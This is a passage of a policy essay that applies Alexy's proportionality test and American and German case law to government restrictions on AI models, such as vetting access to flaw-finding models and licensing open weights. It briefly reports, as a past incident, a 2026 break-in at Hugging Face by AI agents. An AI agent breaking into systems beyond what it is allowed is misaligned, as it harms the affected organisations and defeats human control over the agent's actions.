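Comparing expected losses requires probabilities that nobody can yet estimate reliably. Courts face a similar difficulty whenever a government limits a right to prevent something that has not happened yet. Many use the proportionality test, which requires a restriction to have a legitimate aim, advance that aim, be the mildest effective means of doing so, and do no more harm than good. A restriction that fails any part is disproportionate. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) thinks that courts apply the principle, openly or not, nearly everywhere they review laws against a constitution. His version leaves out the legitimate aim, which courts usually check first.

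### The four steps

Suppose a government restricts a flaw-finding model to vetted users, and the vetting leaves out small hospitals like the technician's. The government must first say what the rule is for. Protecting patients from extortionists is a legitimate aim, but protecting a large developer from cheaper rivals or punishing a supplier after a contract dispute is not. Few restrictions fail at this step, because officials can present almost any rule as protecting somebody. They should still state the aim precisely so that others can check whether the rule advances it. Researchers can check whether hospitals suffer fewer attacks, but not whether a rule advances something as broad as "national security".

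The next requirement, suitability, is that the rule advance its aim at all. This is easy to meet, since a rule that stops only some extortionists passes, but a rule that cannot reduce the harm fails. Vetting customers, for instance, could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and it does little to stop criminals who can download an equally capable model.

The necessity requirement rules out a restriction if a milder measure would protect people equally well. If a register of users, like the one Mill proposed for poisons, would prevent as many attacks as vetting, the government has to choose the register. If the register would prevent only half as many, vetting passes this step, and the government must justify the extra burden of vetting at the next one. Critics therefore can't defeat a restriction on necessity just by naming a gentler measure, because it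 must also work as well, and whether it would for AI is an empirical question.

The last step is balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense. Even an effective restriction that no milder measure could replace may do more harm than it prevents. Criminal penalties for possessing any model that can find software flaws might deter a few more attackers than vetting does, but they would be hard to justify if they stopped most hospitals from testing their own software. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* calls balancing the core of the test, though courts may well settle a case before they reach it.

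The law professor Adrian Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, describes a frontier that helps explain why this step is the hardest. If a policy lies below the frontier, the government can change it to gain both security and liberty. A rule that keeps out the technician but no criminals is an example, since dropping it would make her freer and her hospital safer. On the frontier, any gain in one reduces the other. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) calls the existence of this frontier "unassailable", but we can't infer from its existence whether a given policy has reached it. The suitability and necessity tests are ways to catch policies below the frontier, but only balancing can choose among the policies on it.

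### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy reduces the last step to a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. To apply the rule, a judge grades the damage on each side as light, moderate or serious. In Alexy's tobacco example, a duty to print health warnings interferes only lightly with a manufacturer's freedom to do business, while a total ban would interfere seriously. The health risks of smoking are great, so the warnings are easy to justify.

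He then expresses the comparison as a fraction, with the right (Pᵢ) on top and the competing aim (Pⱼ) below:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

| | For the right, Pᵢ | For the competing aim, Pⱼ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of interference | Iᵢ: how heavily the restriction interferes with the right | Iⱼ: how heavily the aim would suffer without the restriction | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
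| Abstract weight | Wᵢ: how much the right matters in general, apart from this case | Wⱼ: how much the aim matters in general | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Reliability of the premises | Rᵢ: how sure we are of the loss to the right | Rⱼ: how sure we are of the danger and of the protection | Certain 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

The result, Wᵢ,ⱼ, is the concrete weight of the right, meaning its weight relative to the aim in this case. If it is above 1, the right prevails and the restriction is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim prevails, and if it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate.

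Iⱼ measures how much the lack of a restriction would set back the aim, so it already accounts for marginal risk. If attackers could do the same damage without the new model, Iⱼ should be low, however severe the damage.

Reliability is different from probability, though the two are easy to confuse. An analyst might be certain that a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, or merely find it plausible that the chance is one in ten. Alexy has no separate symbol for probability. The simplest way to include it is to lower Iⱼ when the harm is less likely, since a small chance of a harm is a lesser loss than the harm itself.

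Alexy includes reliability because of his Epistemic Law of Balancing, under which the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its premises must be. A government can follow both this law and Feinberg's maxim, which lowers the required probability as the feared harm gets worse.

### A worked example

Vetting denies the technician the model, but she can still pay a vetted firm to test the hospital's software. If that is a moderate interference, Iᵢ is 2. Her loss of access is certain, so Rᵢ is 1. The attacks that the government fears could close emergency departments, so Iⱼ is 4. Both sides want to protect patients, so the abstract weights are equal and cancel. The result depends on Rⱼ, the reliability of the evidence for the danger and for the protection that vetting offers.

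If the government has only a threat scenario that nobody can rule out, its premises are "not evidently false", and the restriction fails with a result of 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2. If capability tests then make the premises plausible, the result falls to 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, a tie. If investigators can show from a record of attacks that open sale causes the harm and that vetting prevents it, the premises are certain, and the restriction passes with a result of 2 / (4 × 1) = 1/2.

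The same calculation for lighter and heavier restrictions, always against a serious harm, gives these results:

| Interference with access | Not evidently false (1/4) | Plausible (1/2) | Certain (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1), such as a short form | 1, ties | 1/2, passes | 1/4, passes |
| Moderate (2), such as vetting | 2, fails | 1, ties | 1/2, passes |
| Serious (4), such as criminal penalties | 4, fails | 2, fails | 1, ties |

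Each step up in the burden requires one step up in the evidence. Preventing a serious harm can at most balance a serious interference, even when the harm is certain.

Ties matter because many proposed AI restrictions can fairly be described as moderate limits based on plausible evidence of grave harm. Alexy says that balancing does not determine the result in a tie but leaves discretion, which affects how courts and legislatures divide power. If judges defer to the legislature, the restriction survives a tie. The technician wins under the presumption of liberty, and the arithmetic can't settle which approach is right.

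Alexy also works backwards from a court's ruling to how serious the interference was. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban on cannabis although it found the legislature's factual assumptions only "maintainable", his middle grade of reliability. A serious interference would have failed on such evidence, so he infers that this one was at most moderate. Someone who thinks any criminal ban is obviously serious could equally infer that the court was wrong. Officials who have already decided to ban an AI tool could use the same method to call their ban moderate.

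The premises on the technician's side can be uncertain too. She certainly loses a choice, but it is only plausible that her hospital's flaws will go unrepaired as a result. If an official counts only the lost choice, the interference is perhaps light but certain (1 × 1). If he also counts the unrepaired flaws, the interference is moderate but only plausible (2 × 1/2). Both come to 1, so with plausible evidence of danger the restriction now passes at 1/2, where before it had tied. Critics who demand good evidence that access is harmful therefore need good evidence that losing it is harmful too.

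### What the scores hide

An attack that closes a region's emergency departments and an epidemic that kills 10 million people both score 4, the highest score on the scale. A moderate restriction supported by only the weakest evidence therefore fails by the same margin against either danger. Anyone who accepts Feinberg's maxim will find that hard to believe. The reliability scale is just as compressed. Its lowest score is a quarter of its highest, although estimates of the chance of a catastrophic epidemic could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

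The obvious remedy is to give catastrophes a higher number, but then the choice of number can decide the case. With a moderate limit (2) and the weakest evidence (1/4), scoring a catastrophe at 8 gives 2 / (8 × 1/4) = 1, a tie. Scoring it at 16 gives 1/2, and the restriction passes.

Alexy refines the scale by dividing each of its three grades into three, so that interferences range from very trivial to very serious. The nine scores double at each step, from 1 to 256. A limit in the middle of the moderate range now scores 16. The closed emergency departments, at the bottom of the serious range, score 64, and the epidemic, at the top, scores 256. If the reliability scores stay the same, a restriction based on the weakest evidence ties against the closed emergency departments, since 16 / (64 × 1/4) = 1. It passes easily against the epidemic, since 16 / (256 × 1/4) = 1/4. The epidemic now counts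 for more than the closed emergency departments, but only four times as much.

Alexy allows for a finer scale of reliability as well. If its nine scores halve at each step, from 1 down to 1/256, evidence in the middle of the weakest third scores 1/128. Weighing the restriction against the catastrophe then gives 16 / (256 × 1/128) = 8, so the restriction fails badly, even though the evidence about the epidemic and the model has not changed.

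When reliability and abstract weight are equal on both sides, the verdict depends only on how the two intensities rank, so any scale that gives greater intensity a higher score produces the same result. Once a judge multiplies intensity by reliability, the gaps between the scores also matter, and no legal rule sets them. *Una vez más*, a paper on a rival version of the formula, accepts both of Alexy's laws of balancing but calls his mathematical expression of them highly open to criticism.

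Giving principles equal abstract weights is also a choice. Alexy gives the right to life a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes. If officials score patients' lives at 4 and the technician's freedom at 1, vetting passes even on the weakest evidence, because 2 / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1/2. She would answer that she wants the model in order to protect lives, so her claim also deserves a 4. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, explains abstract weight as a priority of one principle over another that holds however intense the interference is and that other reasons can defeat. That clarifies what the number means, but the two sides could still disagree about which principle covers her claim.

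For Alexy, the numbers illustrate the structure of legal reasoning and don't measure anything, and the real premises are judgments that people have to defend with arguments. He thinks nine grades are about as many as anyone can understand, since nobody knows what a "seriously slightly moderate" interference would be. On this reading, the formula can't settle whether a government should restrict a model, but it can help people find where they disagree. A critic and a defender of vetting may find that they agree about the burden and the harm and differ only over whether the evidence is plausible, which is a question researchers can work on.

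### Whether anyone can weigh liberty against safety

Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, thought that judges weigh rights arbitrarily or out of habit because there are no rational standards for doing so. A related objection is that liberty and safety are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure applies to both. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each matters under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly, and that people can give reasons for their views on this. He points to a German case in which judges weighed a magazine's freedom of expression against the humiliation of a disabled officer it had mocked, with no costs or probabilities to guide them.

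This answer is most convincing when both sides accept the same constitution. A company that decides alone whether to supply the technician has no such document, and two governments that disagree about AI don't share one. Still, the technician either gets the model or doesn't, so whoever decides puts one consideration ahead of another even if they decline to weigh them.

Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which a government may not override merely because society would benefit. Balancing seems to abandon that idea, and *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* discusses critics who complain that balancing deprives rights of their proper force. Alexy replies that a right becomes harder to override the more heavily a measure interferes with it, which is why his scores double instead of rising by equal steps. If a man were imprisoned for life for throwing a cigar stub into the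 street, the interference would score 256 and the reason for it 1. Alexy also thinks that some humiliations are so grave that hardly any reason could justify them. Yet no right is quite a trump on his scale, because a reason of the highest grade can still tie with an interference of the highest grade.

The dispute matters less for access to a model than for punishment. LaFollette's distinction between fundamental rights and claims to a mere means suggests that no one's claim to buy or sell a particular tool trumps other considerations. A right not to be imprisoned for harmless conduct is much more likely to do so.

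Treating some liberties as trumps also has a practical justification. Sunstein says in *Laws of Fear* (quoted in DBx (2020), *Bonus Quotation of the Day*) that sensible governments protect liberties more than ideal case-by-case balancing would. Real officials won't balance ideally, so firm rules are a justifiable second best. For example, a legislature might decide in a calm year that nobody may be imprisoned just for having a general-purpose model on a disk. The rule would still hold in the week after an attack, when officials would tend to score every danger at 4, but it would also hold if a model turned out to be one of Bostrom's black balls. A sensible legislature would therefore add an exception for catastrophes, which frightened officials would try to apply too broadly.

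### Whose liberty pays for whose security

Alexy's fraction gives interference with liberty a single score, which doesn't show who suffers it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this problem in a 2003 article on the image of balance. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* quotes his warning that "the real diminution in liberty may affect some people more than others". The essay *How Does a Country Balance Its National Security With Civil Liberties* (2022), from Colgate University, applies the point to surveillance, which tends to reduce the liberty of people who look a certain way or worship a certain god for the sake of other people's security.

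Averaging can hide such a burden. Suppose vetting shuts out one person in a thousand, and the evidence of serious harm is plausible. Averaged over the whole public, the interference is light, and vetting passes at 1 / (4 × 1/2) = 1/2. For an independent security researcher who loses his livelihood, the interference is serious, and vetting fails at 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2. Scoring the burden on the people who bear it is fairer, but applied strictly, it gives great power to whoever suffers most, and almost every law weighs heavily on somebody. A government can reduce the burden by compensating the people it excludes, as Nozick required, or by giving them a realistic way to qualify.

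An unequal burden is easier to defend when it falls on the people who pose more risk. Kisilevsky (2017) argues that the United States could not justify trying enemy fighters before military commissions by appealing to balance, because the policy arbitrarily limited some people's rights for the sake of other people's security. A rule that denies flaw-finding models to convicted extortionists isn't arbitrary in this sense. Excluding people by nationality, as the June directive did, is arbitrary unless the government can show that nationality predicts misuse.

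The technician loses security as well as liberty, since her hospital is easier to attack without the model. *Safety and Security* considers this kind of case, in which a policy reduces some people's security to increase that of others. It is therefore misleading to describe the dispute over her access as liberty against security, because both sides are asking for protection. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that people tend to return to the metaphor of balance even after they have rejected it.

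In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) later took up the opposing argument that security might be a precondition for enjoying any rights at all, drawing on Henry Shue's *Basic Rights*. If it is, a government that limits one liberty to keep people safe may be protecting all their other liberties. But the people whom a restriction exposes to attack need security for the same reason. The argument therefore supports protecting everyone much more strongly than it supports protecting most people at the expense of a few.

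### Minorities and emergencies

A restriction that falls on only a few people may also be one whose necessity nobody has tested. Sunstein (2004), in *Minimalism at War*, argues that people are unlikely to tolerate a measure that severely burdens many of them unless officials convince them it is necessary. If it burdens only an identifiable few, that check is missing, and political pressure may favour the measure even when it is unjustified. A president also has a strong incentive to take excessive precautions, because voters will punish him severely if he fails to keep them safe. Sunstein (2005), in *Fear and Liberty*, points out that governments under threat often choose selective restrictions over broad ones.

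The technician and the independent researcher fit Sunstein's description of people whom ordinary politics doesn't protect. The leading developers are also few, but they are rich and well connected, and the government shortened its review window while they negotiated over it. The developers' consent to a rule is poor evidence that the rule is fair to users who had no part in the negotiations.

Sunstein wants judges to insist on clear authorization from Congress before the executive intrudes on important interests, to require a fair hearing for anyone who loses liberty, and to keep their rulings narrow. He does not conclude that they should strike down every selective restriction. Judges often lack the information to tell whether an interference is justified, and he thinks they can't realistically guard liberty as strictly in wartime as in peace. In the technician's case, this approach would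 favour a restriction that rests on a statute and gives her a chance to prove who she is.

Vermeule and his fellow law professor Eric Posner reject much of this. Critics of emergency measures often invoke *Carolene Products*, a 1938 Supreme Court case that provides a framework for courts to look especially hard at laws that target minorities. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006), Posner and Vermeule reply that democracy is no more likely to fail during an emergency than in normal times, and that courts are worse at correcting its failures during an emergency. They also doubt that judges should trust the executive less when it acts without a statute. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they conclude that the government should have wide latitude in an emergency, subject to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy.

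Their argument from information is strong for AI. An official who has seen tests of an unreleased model knows things that a judge doesn't, and a judge who wrongly lifts a restriction on a dangerous biology model may be unable to undo the mistake. Their comparison with normal times is less reassuring. *Democratic Failure and Emergencies* notes their concession that minorities may lose in emergencies, as they do at other times. If so, that is as much a reason for judges to be more watchful in normal times as to relax in emergencies.

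Deference also shifts the weighing from courts to officials. Officials who rely on cost-benefit analysis still have to ask whether a restriction works, whether a milder measure would be enough, and what the technician loses. The case for deference is strongest when an attack is under way and a delay of days could be fatal, but it is weak for a licensing system that will operate for years, because a court has time to hear evidence about it.

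Some writers accept judicial deference, but with conditions. *Terror in the Balance*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book of the same name, grants that officials may mean well but argues that judges should still check that each measure is reasonable, as they do for other agencies. *Manufactured Emergencies* proposes that judges stop deferring when they have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it, and that they review the facts behind the claim. Under such a rule, a government that withdrew a flaw-finding model would have to show the court its evidence of danger, even if the court then let the government choose the remedy.

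## How much proof courts have asked for before restricting a predicted harm

Courts have set very different thresholds for how much evidence a restriction needs, mostly in cases about speech and surveillance. The American cases protect speech, so they help the hospital technician only if publishing or using a model counts as speech, which is unsettled.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that did so. Prosecutors had charged them with conspiring to organise such a group and to teach violent overthrow, not with attempting a revolt. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand wrote that courts must ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction on speech needed to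 avoid it (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Dennis v. United States*). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and its leading opinion adopted Hand's test.

Hand's test closely resembles Feinberg's maxim, and almost any restriction can pass it if the feared harm is grave enough. A violent revolution would be so bad that the judges did not need to find it likely. They had no estimate of its probability and relied on the tense state of the world. Justices Black and Douglas dissented, and Fornieri, in *Dennis v. United States*, credits them with a lasting warning about overreaction during panics. Under Hand's test, a government could probably ban open weights today by describing an engineered epidemic and arguing that a model made it slightly more likely.

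The Court later narrowed the Smith Act in two decisions, in 1957 and 1961, by distinguishing advocacy of ideas from advocacy of action, according to Teaching American History's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. The Court never formally overruled *Dennis*, but prosecutors can no longer rely on its test to punish advocacy.

### Deference to official predictions

Judges still defer a good deal to officials on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which is still good law, an American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government had designated both as terrorist organisations, and federal law made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training. The Supreme Court upheld the ban as applied to this teaching. It deferred to the judgment of Congress and the State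 Department that even peaceful support frees a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. Three dissenters objected that the government had not shown how this particular teaching would lead to terrorism.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, look for ways to write AI restrictions that American courts would uphold. They find *Holder* very useful because they read it as allowing the government to act on speculative future harms. They argue that an openly released model with dangerous abilities would, like the training in that case, give violent groups resources they lack. They expect this argument to work for AI-assisted biological weapons, but think some courts may find the risk of humans losing control of AI too abstract.

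The analogy to *Holder* is weaker than they suggest. The ban in that case covered help given to named organisations that officials had already found to be violent, and the Court left people free to speak independently, even in those organisations' favour. A developer that publishes weights is not working with any particular person or group, and the technician is not on any list of terrorists. *Holder* therefore supports a rule against supplying models to designated groups much better than it supports withholding models from everyone.

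### A concrete danger

Germany's Constitutional Court set a higher threshold in a 2006 decision. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched for terrorist "sleepers" by collecting the records of several million people from universities, residents' registries and the national register of foreigners. They filtered these for male students and former students aged 18 to 40 with a connection to Islam or to certain countries. The search found no sleepers. A Moroccan student whose data the police had used filed a complaint.

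The court held that police may run such a search only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as a person's life or the security of the state. A danger is concrete if facts about the specific situation make harm sufficiently probable in the foreseeable future. The general threat since September 2001 was not enough, and neither was tension abroad. The judges agreed with Feinberg that the required probability falls as the feared harm gets worse, but they held that police need facts rather than guesses even for the gravest harm. Judge Evelyn Haas dissented, arguing that the search burdened people only slightly and that the ruling would leave the state largely defenceless. In 2016 the court allowed police to act somewhat earlier against people whose own conduct made a terrorist attack probable.

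Bostrom's Panopticon would fail this test because it would watch everyone on the basis of a general threat. A milder measure, requiring AI providers to hand over every customer's conversations so that police could search for attackers, would treat the technician much as the police treated the student. The state could far more easily justify demanding the records of one account that had been used to try to break into a hospital.

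### Imminent lawless action

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, spoke at a rally about possibly taking "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. According to the National Constitution Center, the case remains good law.

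*Brandenburg* protects people who urge others to break the law, but instructions are a harder case. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

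Instructions can therefore lose protection even when no crime is imminent, if the person who supplies them means to assist one. A developer that sells a general flaw-finding model to hospitals and software firms does not intend to assist a crime, so the state would have a weak case against it under either the final form of the 1995 bill or the ruling on the manual.

### Orders against publication

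American courts demand the most proof when the government tries to stop publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government asked for an order to stop it, and the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher treat his words as the test the government must meet. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so later judges may have more freedom than that test suggests, but courts still presume that such orders are unconstitutional.

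In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The judge granted the injunction even though he accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and would at most help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the magazine's freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war that ended everyone's freedom.

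The injunction lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter revealing much of the same information, and no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Morland's article came out, and no amateur has built a hydrogen bomb since. That is partly because building one also takes nuclear material and an industrial base, so the episode is weak evidence about tools that need neither.

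### Encryption as speech

In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software because officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. It used export controls, the same kind of power it later used against two Anthropic models. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, needed a licence to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. He argued that this requirement was a prior restraint on academic speech. A district court agreed that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, but stressed that much software is not expressive. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court could rule again, so Bernstein's victory does not bind any other court.

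Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online for a course. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

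In January 2000 the US government began to let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified officials. Critics of AI restrictions often cite the episode because encryption later protected online banking and commerce. Officials were right that criminals would use it, but they greatly underestimated how much everyone else would gain. The precedent is less reassuring for AI models that find software flaws, because people can also use them to break into others' systems, whereas encryption mainly protects its user, criminal or not.

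Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software based on what the software does. Mark and Scher list rulings on programs that defeat copy protection, software that simulates nuclear reactors, and files for making untraceable guns. Some judges thought the code was speech, others did not, and one did not decide, but in each case the government's interest in what the code did was strong enough to justify the restriction.

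### Model weights and outputs

When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment protects what language models write. They expect that courts will probably protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, much as they protected Snuffle. Nobody can read trillions of weights for their meaning, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and doubt that courts will protect them.

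The comparison is reasonable but may not be decisive. Nobody reads the grooves on a record for their meaning either, yet a ban on records would restrict music. A developer could argue that weights deserve protection for a similar reason, because people use them to produce text. Mark and Scher acknowledge a version of this objection. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are both functional and expressive, and concede that function and expression are harder to separate in a model because its function is to produce expression.

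Model outputs have a better chance of being protected as speech. A person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking with the help of a tool, even if the tool chooses many of the words. Readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreigners who wrote it had no First Amendment rights, so the technician could claim a right to read what a model tells her about her hospital's software. But as Mark and Scher put it, a crash in a forest is not speech just because somebody hears it, and a model that scans a network and repairs it on its own may be closer to a machine than to a pamphlet. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

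None of this protects the technician from a company that chooses on its own to turn her away, because the First Amendment binds only the government. If officials coerced the company, she or the developer might have a claim, but someone would have to prove the coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

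### Strict scrutiny and a licence for models

If models or their outputs are speech, American courts would apply strict scrutiny to laws that single them out for their content. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts neither much more nor much less than the interest requires. Rules that don't depend on content usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have counted highway safety and energy conservation as important. Strict scrutiny resembles the proportionality test, but it omits the separate step in which judges weigh the benefit against the burden, as in Alexy's formula.

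If Congress required a licence to release any model that can break into simulated company networks, the government would argue that the law regulated the model's capabilities rather than the content of its output, so only intermediate scrutiny applied. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept such restrictions. A rule that no model may explain how to make a pathogen is more clearly about content, since someone has to read the text to enforce it, and it would probably face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher expect a rule against biological weapons to have a fair chance even under strict scrutiny, because its aim is compelling and the Supreme Court has said that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored.

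The cyber licence would be harder to defend under strict scrutiny. It would restrict too much if it kept the model from hospitals with no record of misuse, and too little if criminals could still download an equally capable foreign model. Allowing vetted defenders to use the model would help with the first problem but not the second.

Requiring a licence to speak is also a form of prior restraint. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that usually make such a requirement acceptable. The licensing body must publish clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. A regulator that kept its standards secret or took a year to decide on an application would fail this test, however strong its evidence of danger.

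Classifying AI research would face a far stricter test. Officials could declare a discovery about training methods secret even if a university scientist had made it without government money. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing it like the order against the *New York Times*, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They thought the government had no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to what it knew about nuclear weapons. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can do real damage, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular research paper would cause a catastrophe. Mark and Scher's doubt that research classification would survive in court carries more weight because they support the policy.

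Officials also need authority from Congress, however good their evidence is. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear congressional authorisation before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models in general. If Congress created one that could, judges could still strike down as arbitrary any rule that contradicted the evidence. The agency would have to gather that evidence and take public comments while the models kept changing.

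### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want a high threshold that applies whether or not models are speech. The governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025). The act derives a right to own and use computational resources from the state constitution's protections of property and expression. Government restrictions on private use for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest is compelling only if it is of the highest order and cannot be achieved by less restrictive means. The act's examples include preventing fraud and protecting people from deepfakes, but other interests can also qualify.

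The Montana act counts hardware, software and machine learning as computational resources. If a Montana city required the technician to get a permit before running a flaw-finding model on her hospital's computers, she could challenge the requirement under the act. A state agency that banned open weights would have to meet the same standard as the city. But the act binds only state and local government, so it doesn't cover a federal export order or a company's refusal to sell, which are the restrictions she is most likely to face. A later legislature can also change the act, because it is an ordinary statute.

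ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that such laws make government concentrate on "tangible, evidence-based threats". Their wording doesn't require that. It puts the burden of proof on the government, in line with the presumption of liberty, but doesn't state how probable or imminent a harm must be. A judge who followed *Holder* could therefore find a speculative harm compelling. The word "demonstrably" may require stronger proof, but the act does not define it.

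The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, included a Right to Compute Act in its policy toolkit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Similar bills in other states have moved more slowly than Montana's. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), that state's bill passed the House in March 2026 after a committee backed it 15 to 0. The Senate sent it for further study in May. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 11 submissions in support and 96 against. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) closely copies Montana's and went to a House committee in January 2026.

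The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is broader in one way, since it also protects developing and possessing computational resources. But its definition of a state agency excludes the legislature, so lawmakers could apparently still pass a ban. It also lists the reliable operation of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, which might help the state defend limits on cyber tools. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but as of August the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House.

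### Imminence and tools that nobody can recall

An imminence rule would require the government to wait until harm was about to happen. It could still act then if the model were hosted, but with open weights its last chance comes before release, perhaps months before anyone attempts an attack. No harm is imminent then, and once an attack is imminent, nobody can recall the copies. Applied strictly, the rule would never let the government stop a release, however dangerous the model was.

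The usual reason for requiring imminence also doesn't apply well to some tools. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that if there is time to answer bad ideas through discussion, the remedy is more speech, but discussion can't cure an infection. The judge in the *Progressive* case had another reason not to wait, because he could lift a mistaken injunction but could not take back a published design.

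A defender of the imminence rule can reply that all publication is irrevocable. The *New York Times* could not have taken back the Pentagon Papers, nor could Bernstein have taken back his code. If the government didn't have to show imminence whenever a release was irrevocable, officials could restrict almost anything by predicting that it would eventually do harm. A prediction about next week is soon tested, but an official who predicts a disaster within ten years can't be proved wrong until the ten years have passed. A delay between release and attack also gives people time to respond. A software maker can use it to repair a flaw before criminals exploit it, much as a speaker can answer bad speech with better speech.

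The objection to waiting is convincing for harms that nobody can repair in time, but it only justifies acting earlier and does not excuse weak evidence. The German standard lets officials act before an attack is under way but requires facts about the particular danger. For open weights, a court could treat release as the deadline for acting and still make the government prove that the particular model would add substantially to a harm that defences could not contain. A pathogen-design model might meet that standard if good trials showed that it greatly helped the people likely to misuse it, but so far the trials with trained teams have been small. For most models that find software flaws, the government could probably justify a delay long enough for software makers to repair the worst flaws, but not a permanent ban.

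## Restricting access or building resilience: what a restriction can achieve

The case for a restriction depends partly on how well it works and for how long. A court that lets a government delay the release of a model that finds software flaws, while software makers repair their products, assumes that the delay will keep the model's abilities away from attackers. If criminals can download something equally capable in the meantime, the delay stops only the people who obey it, and it fails the suitability step of the proportionality test.

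### The misuse-use tradeoff

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to estimate whether a restriction does more good than harm by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio divides the share of misuse that a restriction prevents by the share of legitimate use it prevents. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this second ratio, but the version here follows its formula, in which a higher number favours the restriction.) The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit destroyed. Leaving aside the cost of running it, a restriction does net good if the product is above 1.

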